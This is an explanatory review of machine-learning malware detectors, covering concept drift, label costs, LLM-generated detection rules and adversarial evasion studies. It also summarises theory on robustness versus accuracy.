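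The winning combination was also worse at ranking apps than static features alone, placing a random malicious app above a random benign one 79.1% of the time, compared with 84.0%. Some of its advantage in F1 may therefore come from where the detector's fixed threshold happened to fall as the scores shifted.

The share of malware in the test data also affects these F1 scores. It was 62% in 2020 but only about 1% in 2024 and 2025. A detector with a constant TPR of 80% and FPR of 5% would have an F1 of 0.87 with 62% malware and 0.29 with 1.3%. But this can't explain the first collapse, because malware made up 44% of the apps in 2016 and 29% in 2017, close to the 32% in 2014, when the detectors still worked well.

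### How Trident makes and filters its rules

Saul and colleagues found much less decline on Windows. They trained on programs from September 2019 and tested on those from the next twelve months. The F1 score of their static classifier fell from 0.975 to 0.91 over the year. Trident, which combines that classifier with behavioural rules and a language model, had an F1 of 0.975 at both the start and the end.

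Saul and colleagues first asked Google's language model Gemini 3 Pro to classify 1,000 programs directly from their sandbox reports. It caught 96.2% of the malware but flagged 8.8% of the benign programs. One false alarm was a signed program that changed the computer's proxy settings, which control how its web traffic travels. When the researchers turned this behaviour into a rule, the rule matched 158 of 7,006 benign programs, or 2.3%. Researchers can measure how common a behaviour is among benign programs by running a rule on thousands of them, which a language model cannot do from a single report.

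They therefore gave Gemini the reports of 4,307 malicious programs from the first month and asked it to write a rule for each behaviour that distinguished a program from benign software. Gemini wrote 13,998 rules. The researchers kept the 8,648 that matched the program they were written for, matched no benign program from the first month, ran without errors on at least 90% of the files and finished within five minutes.

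Many of these rules described the same behaviour, so a clustering algorithm grouped those with similar names. It produced 704 clusters and left 1,692 rules ungrouped, each of which the researchers treated as its own cluster. A program that matches ten rules in the same cluster therefore counts as showing one suspicious behaviour.

The rules label a program "benign" if it matches no cluster, "uncertain" if it matches one to six, and "malicious" if it matches more than six. Gemini then classifies the uncertain programs using their full reports. This step cut the average false positive rate from 1.6% for the rules alone to 0.24%.

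Trident takes a majority vote of the static classifier, the rules and Gemini. To save money, it runs Gemini only when the static classifier and the rules disagree. If the rules are uncertain and the other two verdicts conflict, the vote is tied. Trident then flags the program if the static classifier's estimated probability of malware is at least 0.99 when Gemini's verdict is "benign", or at least 0.5 when it is "malicious". This tie-break settled 1.2% of the cases.

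| Detector | TPR | FPR | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static classifier | 93.6% | 0.10% | 0.966 |
| Static classifier, retrained monthly | 95.8% | 0.08% | 0.978 |
| Rules with Gemini | 93.6% | 0.24% | 0.966 |
| Neurlux (neural network on behaviour reports) | 92.5% | 0.97% | 0.957 |
| Decision trees on hashed behaviour reports | 91.3% | 2.51% | 0.945 |
| Trident | 96.4% | 0.03% | 0.982 |

These are averages over the test months. The static classifier's performance declined partly because families absent from its training data became more common, rising from 3% of the malware in the first test month to 23% in July 2020. It also got worse on families it had trained on, missing about 15% of their files in the last two months. The rules with Gemini missed 3% to 7% of those families' files each month.

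Saul and colleagues describe a program from the Fynloski family, which first appeared in their data four months after training. The static classifier did not flag the program, but it matched rules from three older families, including DarkKomet. The example is weaker than it looks because antivirus companies have used both names for the same remote-control program. Some of the "new" families may be old ones under other labels.

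The rules mostly failed on programs with sparse reports, such as programs that crashed or detected the sandbox. The static classifier could still classify these programs, which helps explain why the combination did better than either part alone.

### Why the two results differ

The difference between Android and Windows does not fully explain the results. Neurlux and the other ordinary models that Saul and colleagues trained on Windows behaviour reports also lost accuracy during the year. For *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Drift in ML-Based Android Malware Detection* (2025), Sabbah, Jarrar and colleagues trained detectors on Android apps from one year and tested them on apps from other years between 2008 and 2020. Performance was unstable with static, behavioural and combined features, whether the apps ran on real phones or in emulators.

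The difference in time span explains more. A year after training, the behavioural detector in McNdroid still had an F1 of 0.852, and its score collapsed in the results for 2016 and 2017. Trident's test was too short to show whether its rules would avoid a similar collapse. But the two static detectors aged at different rates even in the first year, so the collections must differ in other ways too.

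Kamol and colleagues started with about 1.5 million apps and kept only those with all three kinds of feature available. Saul and colleagues kept only programs with a usable sandbox report. Both filters should help behavioural features, because they remove the files that lack them. Filtering therefore can't easily explain why behavioural features did so badly in McNdroid.

The strongest evidence concerns representation, meaning how a method turns a behaviour report into input it can use. Trident's rules, Neurlux and the decision trees all started from the same collection of reports. The decision trees used a list of 4,096 numbers, made by hashing recorded items such as the names of loaded libraries. Neurlux had a slightly higher F1 than the rules in the first six months but a lower one in the last six. Since the reports were the same, the drift must depend at least partly on how each method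 used them.

McNdroid's behavioural features resemble the hashed list. Text strings and file paths accounted for about half of the behavioural model's total feature importance. Malware often changes such names from one computer to the next, as the endpoint recordings described earlier showed. A rule that describes a technique, such as a way of hiding files, can still match when the names change.

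Duby and colleagues compared behavioural representations more directly, though on a small scale, by training classifiers to identify the families of 1,044 malicious Windows programs. One classifier used counts of the system functions that a program called. Another used counts of its handles, which are references that Windows gives a program to the files, registry keys and other resources it opens. With a random split, F1 was 0.90 for function calls and 0.88 for handles. When the researchers trained on the oldest 80% of programs and tested on the newest 20%, F1 fell to 0.82 for function calls and 0.85 for handles. The second test had only about 200 programs, so the lead for handles could be due to chance.

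Hindsight may also have helped Trident. Gemini's training data ran to January 2025, so the model could have learned which techniques malware used in 2020. An analyst writing rules in September 2019 could not have known them. This breaks the first TESSERACT rule, but checking the dates on the files would not expose the problem.

Saul and colleagues checked whether Gemini had memorised the test files by repeating the process with malware from 2026. The new rules caught 93.9% of 589 test programs, close to the original 94.2%, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation. But the training and test malware both dated from 2026, and the researchers had no new benign programs, so the experiment did not measure how long the rules last or how many false alarms they raise on current software. A fairer test would fix the rules now and run them on programs that appear over the next few years.

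### New features or new labels

New software brings new libraries, functions and web addresses that a detector could use as features. *Is It Overkill?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether adding them helps. It used about 311,000 Android apps from 2015 to 2021, with nine benign apps for each malicious one, and retrained a neural network every month on the previous three months of data. One version selected a new set of 20,000 features at each retraining, while the other kept the 20,000 selected in early 2015.

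The two versions performed almost identically through 2021, with the one using fixed features slightly ahead in the later years. A third network, which the researchers never retrained, got steadily worse. The fixed features' performance is surprising because apps had changed so much. The number of distinct features in the data grew from about 100,000 to 3.6 million, and only about 2,100 of the original 20,000 still appeared in any app by the end. Those 2,100 were evidently enough, as long as retraining kept the network up to date on what they indicated.

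Chen and colleagues found the same on Windows files from 2017 and 2018. McNdroid extends the evidence over a longer period. Kamol and colleagues chose its static features using only apps from 2013. When they retrained a detector each year on all the data so far, it still reached an average F1 of 0.914 with those features by 2025. The same procedure gave 0.756 with behavioural features, so McNdroid's behavioural features were less informative even with current labels.

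Chen and colleagues had correct labels for every app, which few developers can obtain. With those labels, F1 was above 0.8 and adding new features made almost no difference. When they tested DroidEvolver, a detector that labels new apps by a vote of its own models, F1 was only 0.6 to 0.7 and adding new features helped.

However, in work by Ceschin and colleagues, cited by Kalný and colleagues, updating the feature selection as well as the classifier raised F1 by 22% on one Android collection and 9% on another, compared with retraining the classifier alone. Chen and colleagues tested sets of 10,000 to 50,000 features, and a detector that uses far fewer might need its feature list updated sooner.

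### Measuring whether a feature still works

One way to monitor drift is to measure how far each feature's values have moved. Kamol and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 when two sets of values have the same distribution and 1 when they do not overlap. By 2025, call-graph features had moved furthest from their 2013 values, with an average statistic of 0.14. Yet LightGBM had a lower F1 over the later years with behavioural features than with call-graph features. The size of a feature's shift therefore does not reliably show whether the feature still separates malware from benign apps.

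Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, therefore measured whether each feature keeps its link to the label. For feature *j*, let *aⱼ* be +1 if higher values go with malware in the training data, −1 if they go with benign files, and 0 if there is no statistically significant link. Let *bⱼ* be the same for a new batch of files. With *d* features, the stability score is

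β = (1/*d*) × Σ (*aⱼbⱼ* − *cⱼ*),

where *cⱼ* is 1 if exactly one of *aⱼ* and *bⱼ* is zero, and 0 otherwise. A feature adds one to the sum if its link persists and subtracts one if the link reverses, disappears or newly appears. If six out of ten features keep their links, one reverses, two lose theirs and one never had any, then β = (6 − 1 − 2)/10 = 0.3.

Higher stability correlated with higher F1, with a correlation of 0.58 on a collection of Android apps and 0.72 on Windows files from EMBER. But β counts weak and strong links equally, and in a large batch even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. Calculating β also requires labels for the new files, so it can help explain a decline but can't detect one before those labels are available.

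Changes in the model itself can also be a sign of drift. Kalný and colleagues trained small decision trees on successive periods of EMBER2024 and compared which features the trees relied on. The method was most reliable with two-month periods, and no single measure worked best for every pair of malware families.

### The cost of labels

Minnei and colleagues also compared ways to retrain when experts can label only some of the new files. The table shows the TPR of a random forest at an FPR of 1%. BADGE picks a varied batch of files whose labels are likely to change the model most. Pseudo-labels are the detector's own confident predictions, reused as training labels.

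| Labels used for retraining | Windows | Android |
|---|---|---|
| None (never retrained) | 56.6% | 71.9% |
| Pseudo-labels for 10% of new files | 52.1% | 71.8% |
| Expert labels for 1%, chosen at random | 67.0% | 71.6% |
| Expert labels for 1%, chosen by BADGE | 69.0% | 74.4% |
| Expert labels for 10%, chosen at random | 79.0% | 76.0% |
| Expert labels for 10%, chosen by BADGE | 84.8% | 80.6% |
| Expert labels for all new files | 86.7% | 83.1% |

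Pseudo-labels alone made the Windows detector worse, because its mistakes became training data for the next version. Using them for 80% of the files lowered the true positive rate further, to 48.1%. They helped only in small numbers, after experts had labelled 1% or 2% of the files.

With BADGE, labelling a tenth of the files gave most of the benefit of labelling them all. But the Windows collection averages 62,500 files a month, so experts would still have to label about 6,250 each month.

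Kamol and colleagues tested fixed monthly labelling budgets on McNdroid, using an existing method to select apps for experts to label. With static features, the average F1 for 2018–2025 was 0.617 with 50 labels a month, 0.701 with 200, and only 0.705 with 400. With behavioural features, it was 0.461 with 400 labels a month. The choice of method mattered more than the budget, since another existing method, CADE, reached only 0.206 with static features and 400 labels a month.

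Saul and colleagues argue that Trident resists drift far more cheaply than retraining, because it needs no new expert labels. In their test, retraining a static classifier each month with labels for a random 1% of the previous month's files, about 66 files, raised its average F1 from 0.966 to 0.978, close to Trident's 0.982. Instead of labels, Trident needs a sandbox report for every program and payments for Gemini. A company with analysts on its staff might find the labels cheaper, though Trident also had less than half the false positive rate.

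A developer can also avoid some retraining by waiting until the data change. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) trained a one-class support vector machine, which learns what typical files look like without needing labels. They retrained the malware classifier whenever the proportion of unusual files changed by more than a set amount. For a neural network, accuracy was 82.5% without retraining, 96.7% with retraining on every batch, and 94.9% with retraining only after detected drift, which cut the number of retrainings by about 65%. The classifiers distinguished between pairs of Android malware families, and the test included no benign apps. The researchers also tuned the classifiers on the test files, so the reported accuracy is higher than it would be in ordinary use.

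### Unstable data dependencies

A detector can get worse even if the programs it examines stay the same. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google describe unstable data dependencies, which are inputs whose behaviour changes over time, often because another team or model produces them. Even improving an input can do harm, because a model trained on slightly wrong values learns to compensate for the error, and its output becomes wrong when the input is silently corrected.

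Malware detectors have many such inputs, including the file parsers and sandboxes described earlier. Sculley and colleagues suggest keeping a fixed version of an input until the developers have tested its replacement. This prevents unexpected changes, but the fixed version may go out of date, and maintaining several versions costs money.

Keeping software at one version is harder when another company runs it. Saul and colleagues lost access to Gemini 3 Pro during their experiment on 2026 malware and had to use Gemini 3.1 Pro instead. An operator of Trident could keep the existing rules after such a change, since they are ordinary text that runs without Gemini. But the verdicts on uncertain programs would come from the new model, so the operator would need to measure the false positive rate again and perhaps change the threshold of six clusters.

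## How attackers change features on purpose

How easily attackers can evade a detector depends on which features they can change, in which direction and at what cost.

### Changing the numbers or changing the program

Software *g* extracts features *x* = *g(p)* from a program *p*, and the detector gives them a score *f(x)*. In a feature-space attack, a researcher alters *x* directly until the score falls below the detector's threshold. In a problem-space attack, the researcher alters *p* and extracts its features again, so only this kind of attack produces a program that someone could run.

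The distinction hardly matters for image classifiers, because the pixels are the features and any set of pixels is an image. But many lists of program features match no possible program. For example, EMBER's byte counts must add up to the file's size, but a feature-space attack could raise the size without changing the counts. Even when a matching program exists, *g* discards so much information that an attacker can't work backwards from *x* to *p*. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) call this the inverse mapping problem in *REPLICANT*.

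*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sets out four constraints on altering real programs. The attacker needs a practical way to make each change. The altered program must still do what the original did, and it must look plausible to a person who inspects it. The changes must also survive any cleaning before feature extraction, such as the removal of code that never runs. These constraints make attacks harder, but the paper's own attack took less than two minutes on average to get a malicious Android app past a classifier hardened against evasion.

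### Why adding is easier than removing

An attacker can usually add harmless code to malware without affecting the rest of the program, but removing code or permissions may break it. For example, an app that makes money by sending text messages needs permission to send them.

Addition can be enough. DREBIN's score *f(x)* is the sum of the weights *wᵢ* of the items an app contains. If an attacker can only add items, the lowest score within reach is

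*f(x)* + Σ *wᵢ*, summed over absent items with negative weights.

Suppose a detector flags any app that scores 0 or higher. An app scores 1.5 and lacks three items that indicate a benign app, with weights of −0.9, −0.5 and −0.4. Adding all three lowers the score to −0.3, and the app passes with its malicious items intact. But real code rarely contains just one item. If the added code also brings in an item with a weight of 0.3, the score is 0 and the detector still flags the app.

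McFadden and colleagues tested an attack, REPLICANT, that could add several thousand code fragments taken from benign Android apps but could not remove anything. They trained it on one detector to choose which fragments to add and when to submit the altered app, then used it against another detector that returned only a verdict. The attack success rate, the share of initially detected malware that passes after alteration, averaged 78.8% within 20 submissions across 1,764 pairings of training and target detectors. Choosing fragments at random still succeeded 59.4% of the time, so much of the success came from being able to add benign code at all.

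Windows detectors have the same weakness. *PhantomCall* (2026) describes an attack that adds functions which run but have no effect. The attack got 85% to 100% of malware past three static detectors, depending on the detector and its threshold. Between 86% and 97% of the altered programs tested in a sandbox kept their malicious behaviour. Retraining on altered malware cut the attack's success rate to between 26% and 83%. Rules for detecting the added structure flagged every altered program, but also 9.5% to 17.4% of benign ones, far too many for a product.

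### What each change costs

If changing feature *i* costs the attacker *cᵢ*, the attacker's problem is to

minimise Σ *cᵢ* over the changed features, subject to *f(x′)* < τ,

where *x′* must belong to a working program. The cost may be money, computing time or a programmer's effort. A feature that is expensive to change protects the detector only if the attacker can't offset it with cheaper ones.

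*Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0* scores evidence on a five-level version of the Pyramid of Pain. It comes from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which is run by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation.

| Level | Evidence | What an attacker must do to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Values that change easily, such as file names | Change the value |
| 2 | Features of a tool the attacker brings | Modify the tool |
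| 3 | Features of a tool already on the victim's system | Avoid that tool or find a way to alter it |
| 4 | Behaviour shared by some ways of carrying out a technique | Carry out the technique differently |
| 5 | Behaviour that every known way requires | Give up the technique or invent a new way |

The Center's *Level 1* includes IP addresses and domain names, since an attacker can move to a new server or register a new name. File size would also belong there by the same definition, because an attacker can pad a file with unused bytes with almost no effort. Shrinking the file is harder, but an attacker may not need to do that.

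Imported functions are closer to level 2. An attacker can easily add an unused import, but removing a necessary one means rewriting the code that depends on it. Encrypting the victim's files is a level 5 feature for ransomware, provided the detector can recognise encryption however the program does it. If the detector recognises only one encryption tool, the feature is at level 2 or 3, even though it is based on behaviour.

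The Center for Threat-Informed Defense scores an example detection rule for AdFind, a tool that lists the users and computers in a company's directory. The rule requires both the tool's file name and some of its command options. The options score 2 but the file name scores 1, and the rule gets the lower score because an attacker can evade it by changing either one. If the rule instead checks the original file name stored in the file's header, its score rises to 2, because an attacker would have to edit or recompile the tool to change the header.

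A second score is based on where the evidence comes from. On Windows, attackers can avoid records from applications more easily than records from the kernel, the core of the operating system. Both scores are meant for cases where attackers have not tampered with the records, and neither includes the defender's cost of collecting them.

A high level does not make a feature accurate, either. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) measures precision separately because benign programs may also do things that attackers can't avoid. It also proposes counting how many known ways of carrying out a technique a set of rules can detect. For example, rules that detect two of eight ways to schedule a program on Windows would score 2/8. An attacker could then switch to one of the other six without disguising anything.

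### Whether behaviour is harder to fake

In *Tarallo*, Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues tested an attack on two neural networks that classify a program by the sequence of Windows functions it calls in a sandbox. The attack kept all the original calls and added others chosen to make the sequence look benign. If attackers could disguise code but not behaviour, as is commonly believed, attacks on behavioural detectors should mostly fail.

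The attack succeeded more than 97% of the time when it altered only the recorded sequences and added at most 20% extra calls. Adding calls at random under the same limit succeeded about 27% of the time. In one collection of malware, the successful attack needed an average of 27 extra calls, and half of the programs needed 12 or fewer.

They then altered the actual programs and ran them again. This was harder because a program's calls vary from run to run, so an added call may end up in the wrong place. The table compares changes prepared for the longest recorded run with changes prepared for several runs at once. In both cases, the attacker had full knowledge of the detector.

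| Limit on extra calls | Success, longest run | Success, several runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59.9% of 416 runs | 87.0% of 723 runs |
| 20% | 56.9% of 800 runs | 74.7% of 1,120 runs |
| 120% | 57.0% of 1,414 runs | 64.8% of 1,571 runs |

Digregorio and colleagues report success rates of up to 99%, but that figure comes from 73 runs of programs to which the attack could add only a few kinds of call. The table may also overstate the attack's success. The number of runs grows as the limit loosens, which suggests that the totals leave out programs for which the attack found no solution within the limit.

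The attack succeeded 47% to 63% of the time against the other network, which the attacker knew nothing about. That detector was a poor stand-in for a commercial product. It could not reliably recognise the original malware at a false positive rate of 0.1%, so the researchers used thresholds with false positive rates between 10% and 32.5%.

About 89% of the altered programs kept their original function. The true share could be higher, because ordinary variation between runs can look like damage. Behaviour varies more on users' computers than in a sandbox, which might make the attack less reliable there, but Digregorio and colleagues did not test this.

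These results contradict the belief for detectors that read call sequences. They don't show that attackers can hide the harmful action itself, because the attack removed nothing. Ransomware altered in this way would still encrypt files. A detector that relied on the surrounding calls could miss it, but one that looked for the encryption would have the same evidence as before. Trident's rules, for example, count suspicious behaviours, and harmless additions would not normally lower that count.

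*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) seems to give much stronger support for behavioural features. It compares static and behavioural detectors on Android apps from 2008 to 2020, using feature-space attacks. For apps from the emulator collection, the more effective attack succeeded 22.2% of the time against static features and 0.3% of the time against behavioural features. For those from real phones, the rates were 18.2% and 0.2%.

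The limits on the attack explain at least part of the gap. The behavioural features were counts of system calls, and the attack could change each count by at most one. A program that makes thousands of calls would barely look different. The static features were yes-or-no values, so changing one by a single unit reversed it. The researchers also did not build the altered apps, and some of the successful changes might have stopped the apps from working.

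### Drift and evasion together

Detectors become easier to evade as they age. REPLICANT evaded detectors with 70.0% of malware from the same year as the detectors' training data, 78.7% from one year later, 89.4% from two years later and 95.4% from three years later. Many attackers would not need to change their malware at all, since the detectors misclassified 63.8% of unmodified malware from 2022.

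The longitudinal Android study found a similar pattern. It compared accuracy under attack with accuracy on apps from the training year, and the drop tended to grow with the gap between training and test years (rank correlations from 0.56 to 0.76). Some of this was ordinary drift, because accuracy under attack includes mistakes the detector would have made without the attack.

Retraining on all earlier years reduced the average loss for static features from 10.5 to 3.6 percentage points in the emulator collection and from 9.6 to 1.4 in the phone collection. For behavioural features, the loss grew from 18.0 to 22.7 points in the emulator collection and from 16.9 to 18.7 in the phone collection. More training data therefore does not reliably reduce the loss, perhaps because the newer detector learns from outdated behaviour.

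McFadden and colleagues tested updating and hardening separately. For updating, they used active learning, which selected the 400 most informative new apps each month for experts to label. For hardening, they used adversarial training, which adds altered malware to the training data with its correct label. The table shows averages across seven Android detectors over three years. AUT (area under time) is the area under the curve of F1 score over time, and the last two columns give attack success rates.

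| Method | AUT | Attacker with full access to the detector | Attacker who sees only verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.267 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Active learning | 0.498 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Hardening once | 0.295 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Hardening once, then active learning | 0.479 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Hardening once, then both at each update | 0.490 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Active learning nearly doubled the AUT but left the attack almost as effective as before. Hardening stopped nearly all of the attacks but did little about drift. McFadden and colleagues call the two problems largely independent, though their solutions can interfere with each other. Updating a hardened detector with ordinary labelled apps undid some of its protection, but adding newly altered malware at each update restored that protection.

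The near-zero success rates make the defence look stronger than it is, because these attackers learned a strategy at the start and never revised it. In a separate test, attackers with full access trained again on the hardened detectors and succeeded 9.9% of the time. Hardening also lowered the average F1 in the first test month from 0.804 to 0.748.

A larger weakness appeared when the attacker had new code fragments. McFadden and colleagues hardened detectors using half of their collection of fragments. An attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, while one with the whole collection succeeded 91.3% of the time. The detectors had learned to resist particular fragments rather than added code in general, so a defender would have to keep finding new fragments before attackers did.

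Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, found a similar limit on Windows. Their detector turns each file into an image and classifies it with a neural network. Each month it trains on 500 newly labelled files and older ones, and learns to represent both groups the same way. This helps with drift, but a feature-space attack with full access to the network got all the tested malware past the detector.

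A problem-space attack that altered real files and saw only the detector's score succeeded 13% of the time. The attacker's weaker access and the detector's design may each explain some of the difference. The same attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against a network that reads raw bytes, so 13% is not a general estimate of how often altered files evade detection.

Adversarial training reduced the feature-space attack's success rate to as little as 3.2%, but gave no consistent protection against altered files. Training on altered files reduced the file-altering attack's success rate to 5.1%, but the feature-space attack still succeeded every time. A defender who tested only one kind of attack could therefore badly misjudge the detector.

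The drop in TPR and the training time depended on which files Li and colleagues altered for training. Altering only the recent files lowered the TPR on ordinary malware by at most 4 percentage points and increased the training time from 0.24 to 0.76 hours. Altering the older files too reduced the attack's success rate to about 3%, but it lowered the TPR by 32 to 44 points and took 18.4 hours. Since attackers have to deliver working programs, altering only the recent files is probably the more useful defence, but Li and colleagues tested it against only one way of altering real files.

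## Why accuracy and robustness can conflict

The Android detectors that McFadden and colleagues hardened against altered malware did worse on ordinary apps. Image classifiers show the same pattern. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as dogs and trucks. Ordinary training gave 92.2% accuracy on unaltered images (standard accuracy) and 0% when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range (robust accuracy). Adversarial training on the most damaging permitted changes raised robust accuracy to 41.9% but lowered standard accuracy to 79.6%.

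The 12.6-point loss could come from a poor training method or from the data. Tsipras and colleagues used a simple artificial problem to show that the data alone can make such a loss unavoidable.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

Each input has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. For a detector, +1 could mean malicious and −1 benign. The strong feature *x*₁ equals *y* with probability *p* and −*y* otherwise. Each of the *d* weak features follows a normal distribution with mean η*y* and variance 1.

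Suppose *p* = 0.95, *d* = 10,000 and η = 3/√*d* = 0.03. The strong feature alone gives 95% accuracy. The sign of one weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 is much more reliable. It has mean η*y* and standard deviation 1/√*d*, so its sign is right with probability

Φ(η√*d*) = Φ(3) = 99.87%,

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*.

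An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can shift each weak feature by that amount towards the wrong label, which moves its mean from η*y* to −η*y*. The average of the weak features then gives the right label with probability Φ(−3) = 0.13%, even though the change to each one is tiny compared with its standard deviation of 1. The same shift moves the strong feature only from 1 to 0.94, or from −1 to −0.94, so its sign still gives 95% accuracy. The strong feature keeps its sign whenever 2η is less than 1, which here requires more than 36 weak features.

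### Why no classifier avoids the conflict

Tsipras and colleagues proved a limit that applies to every possible classifier, however it combines the strong feature with the weak ones. The proof works because, after the shift, the weak features have exactly the distribution they would have for the opposite label.

We say that the weak features point to a label when they are drawn from that label's distribution. Let *u* be how often the classifier predicts a different label when the strong and weak features point to the same one. Let *v* be how often it predicts the strong feature's label when they disagree.

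On unaltered inputs, the weak features always point to the true label. They disagree with the strong feature in a share 1 − *p* of cases, and siding with the strong feature is then a mistake. If standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

*pu* + (1 − *p*)*v* ≤ δ.

Under attack, the weak features always point to the wrong label. They disagree with the strong feature in a share *p* of cases, and siding with the strong feature is then correct. Accuracy under this attack is therefore *pv* + (1 − *p*)*u*. Because *p* is at least 1/2,

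*pv* + (1 − *p*)*u* ≤ *p*/(1 − *p*) × [(1 − *p*)*v* + *pu*] ≤ δ*p*/(1 − *p*).

For *p* = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the limit on robust accuracy is 19%. The features disagree on 5% of unaltered inputs, and a classifier with 99% standard accuracy can follow the strong feature on at most a fifth of these. Under attack, the features disagree on 95% of inputs, and a fifth of 95% is 19%. With 96% standard accuracy, the limit rises to 76%. With 95%, it is also 95%, which the strong feature achieves by itself.

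More training data would not remove the limit, which applies even to a classifier that knows the distributions exactly. But the limit does depend on the attacker being able to reverse all the weak features at once. If the attacker could shift each weak feature by only η/2, their average would still give the right answer 93.3% of the time. Attackers who have to keep a program working may not be able to change every feature they want to.

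### Robust and non-robust features in photographs

The artificial problem matters more if real data also contains predictive features that small changes can reverse. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for such features in photographs. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an input *x* into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label *y*, meaning that the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each input.

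A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust, which makes it one kind of brittle feature. In the artificial problem, the attack lowers the average of each weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03 and that of the strong feature from 0.90 to 0.84.

In their main experiment, the researchers took each CIFAR-10 training photograph, picked another class at random, altered the photograph slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and labelled it with that class. A person would see, for example, a dog labelled "truck". A new network trained on these apparently mislabelled photographs classified 63.3% of the unaltered test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

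A second version is more convincing. The researchers labelled every photograph with the next class on the list instead of a random one, so every dog was labelled "frog". A network that learned to recognise visible dogs from these photographs would call every test dog a frog. The new network was still right on 43.7% of the test photographs, so it must have learned something useful from the tiny alterations. When the researchers made the alterations with an adversarially trained network instead, accuracy fell to 25.2% with random classes and 5.8% with shifted ones.

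They also tried to remove the non-robust features. For each training photograph, they took an unrelated photograph and altered it until it produced the same response in the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network as the training photograph did. The resulting "robust" collection should mainly contain the features that network used. The table compares networks trained on this collection with others. The last two columns show results under a limit on the total change to a photograph, measured as the straight-line distance between its old and new pixel values.

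| Training photographs | Training method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, limit 0.25 | Robust accuracy, limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| "Robust" collection | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Same method, using an ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the changed data produced a partly robust network, so the features available in the data affect robustness. But this network was much less robust than one trained adversarially on the original photographs, and its standard accuracy was lower too.

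Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both experiments. Training on mislabelled photographs gave similar results, with 62.0% for random classes and 33.4% for shifted ones. Training on the "robust" collection gave a robust accuracy of only 2.0% against a different attack, which could change each pixel by up to 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the network trained on the collection had again learned non-robust features from it. Filtering the training data therefore does not guarantee that a model will use only robust features.

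They also found that some successful attacks do not use features of the data. They compared each attacked network with four copies trained from different random starting points. If an alteration barely affected the copies, it probably exploited a quirk of the attacked network. About 40% of successful attacks on an ordinary network were of this kind when each pixel could change by at most 3/255, but only 0.2% were when the limit was 8/255.

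This distinction matters for the trade-off between robustness and accuracy, because removing a quirk does not remove useful information. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours networks whose errors stay low when their internal weights change slightly, made such attacks much rarer. Earlier researchers had found that the method gave some robustness to small changes without lowering standard accuracy. But Crawford and colleagues found that it left the network's features as easy to alter as before.

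### When the classes are far apart

Networks can learn non-robust features even when they don't need them. Ilyas and colleagues themselves describe a problem where a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training picks a brittle one. Adversarial training finds the robust classifier.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that such a classifier should exist for common image collections. They call data *r*-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2*r* apart. For a detector, let *D*₋(*x*) be the distance from input *x* to the nearest possible benign input, and *D*₊(*x*) the distance to the nearest possible malicious one. Then define

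*f*(*x*) = (*D*₋(*x*) − *D*₊(*x*)) / 2*r*

and flag *x* when *f*(*x*) is positive. For a malicious input, *D*₊ is 0 and *D*₋ is at least 2*r*, so *f* is at least 1. Changing the input by a distance *s* can change each of the two distances by at most *s*, so it lowers *f* by at most *s*/*r*. Any change smaller than *r* therefore leaves *f* above zero. The same argument works for benign inputs, so the classifier is right on every input before and after the attack.

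The researchers measured the distance between two photographs as the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, the closest training photographs from different classes were 0.212 apart, while attacks in experiments usually change each pixel by at most 0.031. Three other image collections also had gaps of more than twice the usual attack limit, excluding a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.

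This result is consistent with the bound from the artificial problem because the two rest on opposite assumptions about the data. In the artificial problem, the bell curves overlap and the strong feature is sometimes wrong, so the same input can come from either class. Yang and colleagues assume that a gap separates the classes and that the attacker's changes are too small to cross it.

A good classifier may exist and still be hard to learn. The formula uses the distance to every possible benign and malicious input, but a developer has only a sample. In the researchers' CIFAR-10 experiments, an adversarially trained network correctly classified about 93% of attacked training photographs but only 43.5% of attacked test photographs. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) makes the same point in theory. It constructs a family of problems where a perfectly robust classifier always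 exists and a perfectly accurate one is easy to learn. It warns against concluding from this that a robust one can also be learned.

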